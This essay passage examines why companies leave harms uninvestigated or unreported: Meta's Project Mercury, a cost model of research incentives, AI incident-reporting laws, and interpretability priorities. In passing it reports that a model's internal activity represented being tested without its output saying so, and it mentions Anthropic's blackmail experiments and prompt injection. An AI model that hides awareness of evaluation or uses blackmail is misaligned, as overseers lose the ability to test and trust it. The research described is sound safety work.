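The allegations against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are more serious. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study code-named Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents quoted by Carrier Management (2025). American school districts that are suing Meta obtained the documents and allege that the company called off further work instead of publishing the result. A Meta spokesman replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed and that it had worked diligently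 to make its products safer, as The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) reports.

Meta's objection is plausible. Participants in such a study know that they have given up Facebook, and people who expect to feel better after quitting may report that they do. But a flawed method is usually a reason to design a better study. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes other court documents, which indicate that Meta rebuffed employees who wanted to study its effects on teenagers' health. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose which documents to emphasize and may have left out research that Meta did support. Project Mercury also measured the effect of Facebook as a whole, so it provides little evidence about the AI that selects what users see.

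A company can have a financial reason not to investigate, even if the investigation is free. Suppose a product causes 10 in harm, but the company expects to pay only 1 because nobody can prove the connection. A study would reveal a safeguard that prevents the harm and costs 4, but it would also give victims enough evidence to make the company pay 6 if the harm continued. The company would then buy the safeguard and end up 3 worse off than if it had never run the study, although society would be 6 better off. If the company already had to pay 9 of the 10, it would gain 5 from the same study.

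The philosopher O'Connor (2026) points out in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* that it is hard to prove social media causes the damage to young people's mental health, which makes scientific evidence especially valuable in these lawsuits. A company's own research can be the best evidence against it. Kerr (2026) reports in *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction* that lawyers for 29 states accused Meta in August 2026 of covering up internal findings that Instagram was addictive for teenagers. Executives at other companies may well conclude that it is safer not to do such research. But they also have reasons to do it, because a court can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about, and a study that finds no harm helps the defense.

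Companies have much the same reason to keep incidents to themselves. The European Union's AI Act gives them 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death. California's law covers "critical safety incidents," such as a loss of control that injures someone, and New York has adopted the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European definition leaves out near misses and that AI has no widely used system for collecting them, unlike other dangerous industries. Misleading an airline passenger would not count as a serious incident under any of these laws. Reporting such cases is voluntary, and a company that reports them looks more dangerous than a rival that says nothing. This helps explain why incident databases contain so little about causes.

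A company may fail to report a harm without meaning to hide it, because it never detected the harm. In one study of cloud services for generative AI, which Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 percent of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

### A question that money has not answered

Interpretability researchers try to explain how the calculations inside a model produce its answers. Interpretability is the largest branch of safety research in Silva's count, with 761 of the 2,182 papers, and Anthropic has had a team working on it for years. The company would gain a great deal from fully understanding a model, since its engineers could then find the source of a fault and remove it. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on December 3 that the team had shifted away from trying to understand models completely. A full account of their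 mechanisms has proven difficult, and the team now favors work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

This gap is hard to blame on a lack of interest or money. Difficulty was only one of Anthropic's reasons. Lindsey also explained that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that the company needs to find out why its models have misbehaved. Researchers moved from a slower question to more urgent work, and that is partly an institutional choice.

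Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks researchers abandoned the original approach because they misread the evidence. Early studies found single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks were hopelessly tangled. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that these mixed responses came mostly from ordinary faults in the design of an early image model. With later improvements to that design, he found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the model's last layer easy to interpret. He calls his explanation a working hypothesis. If it is correct, a reasonable but false belief held the field back, much as one did at Boeing, and extra funding might have been spent on work that repeated the mistake.

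### How new knowledge changes incentives

Knowledge also affects incentives. Before the first audit of face-analysis software, Microsoft faced little pressure over its errors on darker-skinned women because nobody had published the error rate. Regulators also need measurements, since they can set a limit on a harm only if someone can measure it. The Project Mercury documents gave the school districts evidence for their lawsuits, and The Markup's *'We're basically pushers'* (2026) suggested that embarrassing documents from lawsuits like theirs might lead to federal regulation.

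A discovery can also make a safeguard cheap enough for a deployer to adopt without any change in the law, as in the earlier cost model. Once a check exists, a company also has more trouble justifying skipping it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a possible example. The researchers trained one model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activity the description must contain. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model's internal activity sometimes represented being in a test when its output didn't mention this. A few years ago, no court could have called a developer negligent for failing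 to look for this, but one eventually might if the method becomes cheap and reliable.

### Could the institutional explanation be wrong?

The institutional explanation becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders use it to explain every possible outcome. They can say that interpretability would have succeeded with ten times the budget, and nobody can disprove this because one can always imagine a larger budget. They can also say that hallucination persists because companies don't care enough and, if it disappeared next year, that companies had finally begun to care. Used this way, the explanation doesn't help determine whether research or regulation would have prevented a particular harm.

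The institutional explanation for missing knowledge can still be tested if it covers only gaps that someone could have closed before the harm, using a known method, at a lower cost than the harm the answer was likely to prevent. A record from the time should also show that someone had raised the question, to guard against hindsight.

OpenAI's late study of its users falls within this limit, because its staff had raised the question in 2020 and the methods had long existed. So does Meta's decision on Project Mercury, if the school districts' account is accurate and a sounder study was feasible. Prompt injection and the full interpretation of a model fall outside it, since nobody knows what experiment would solve them. The health-care program that predicted cost is harder to place. A hospital could easily have checked whether patients with equal scores were equally sick, but there is no record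 that anyone suggested it.

This limit will exclude some real institutional failures. For example, if governments had spent heavily on AI security in the 1990s, engineers might now have a defense against hidden instructions. But no document or comparison could show this, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

Within the limit, the explanation makes the risky prediction that companies will know much more about harms that cost them money than about harms that fall on other people. OpenAI's early interest in how often people used ChatGPT, and its later interest in how they felt, fits this prediction fairly well. Anthropic's blackmail experiments do not, since the company looked for a danger that had cost it no money and then published what it found. One could reply that Anthropic gains customers from a reputation for safety, but the explanation is then unfalsifiable again unless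 one also specifies which dangers such a company would decline to look for.
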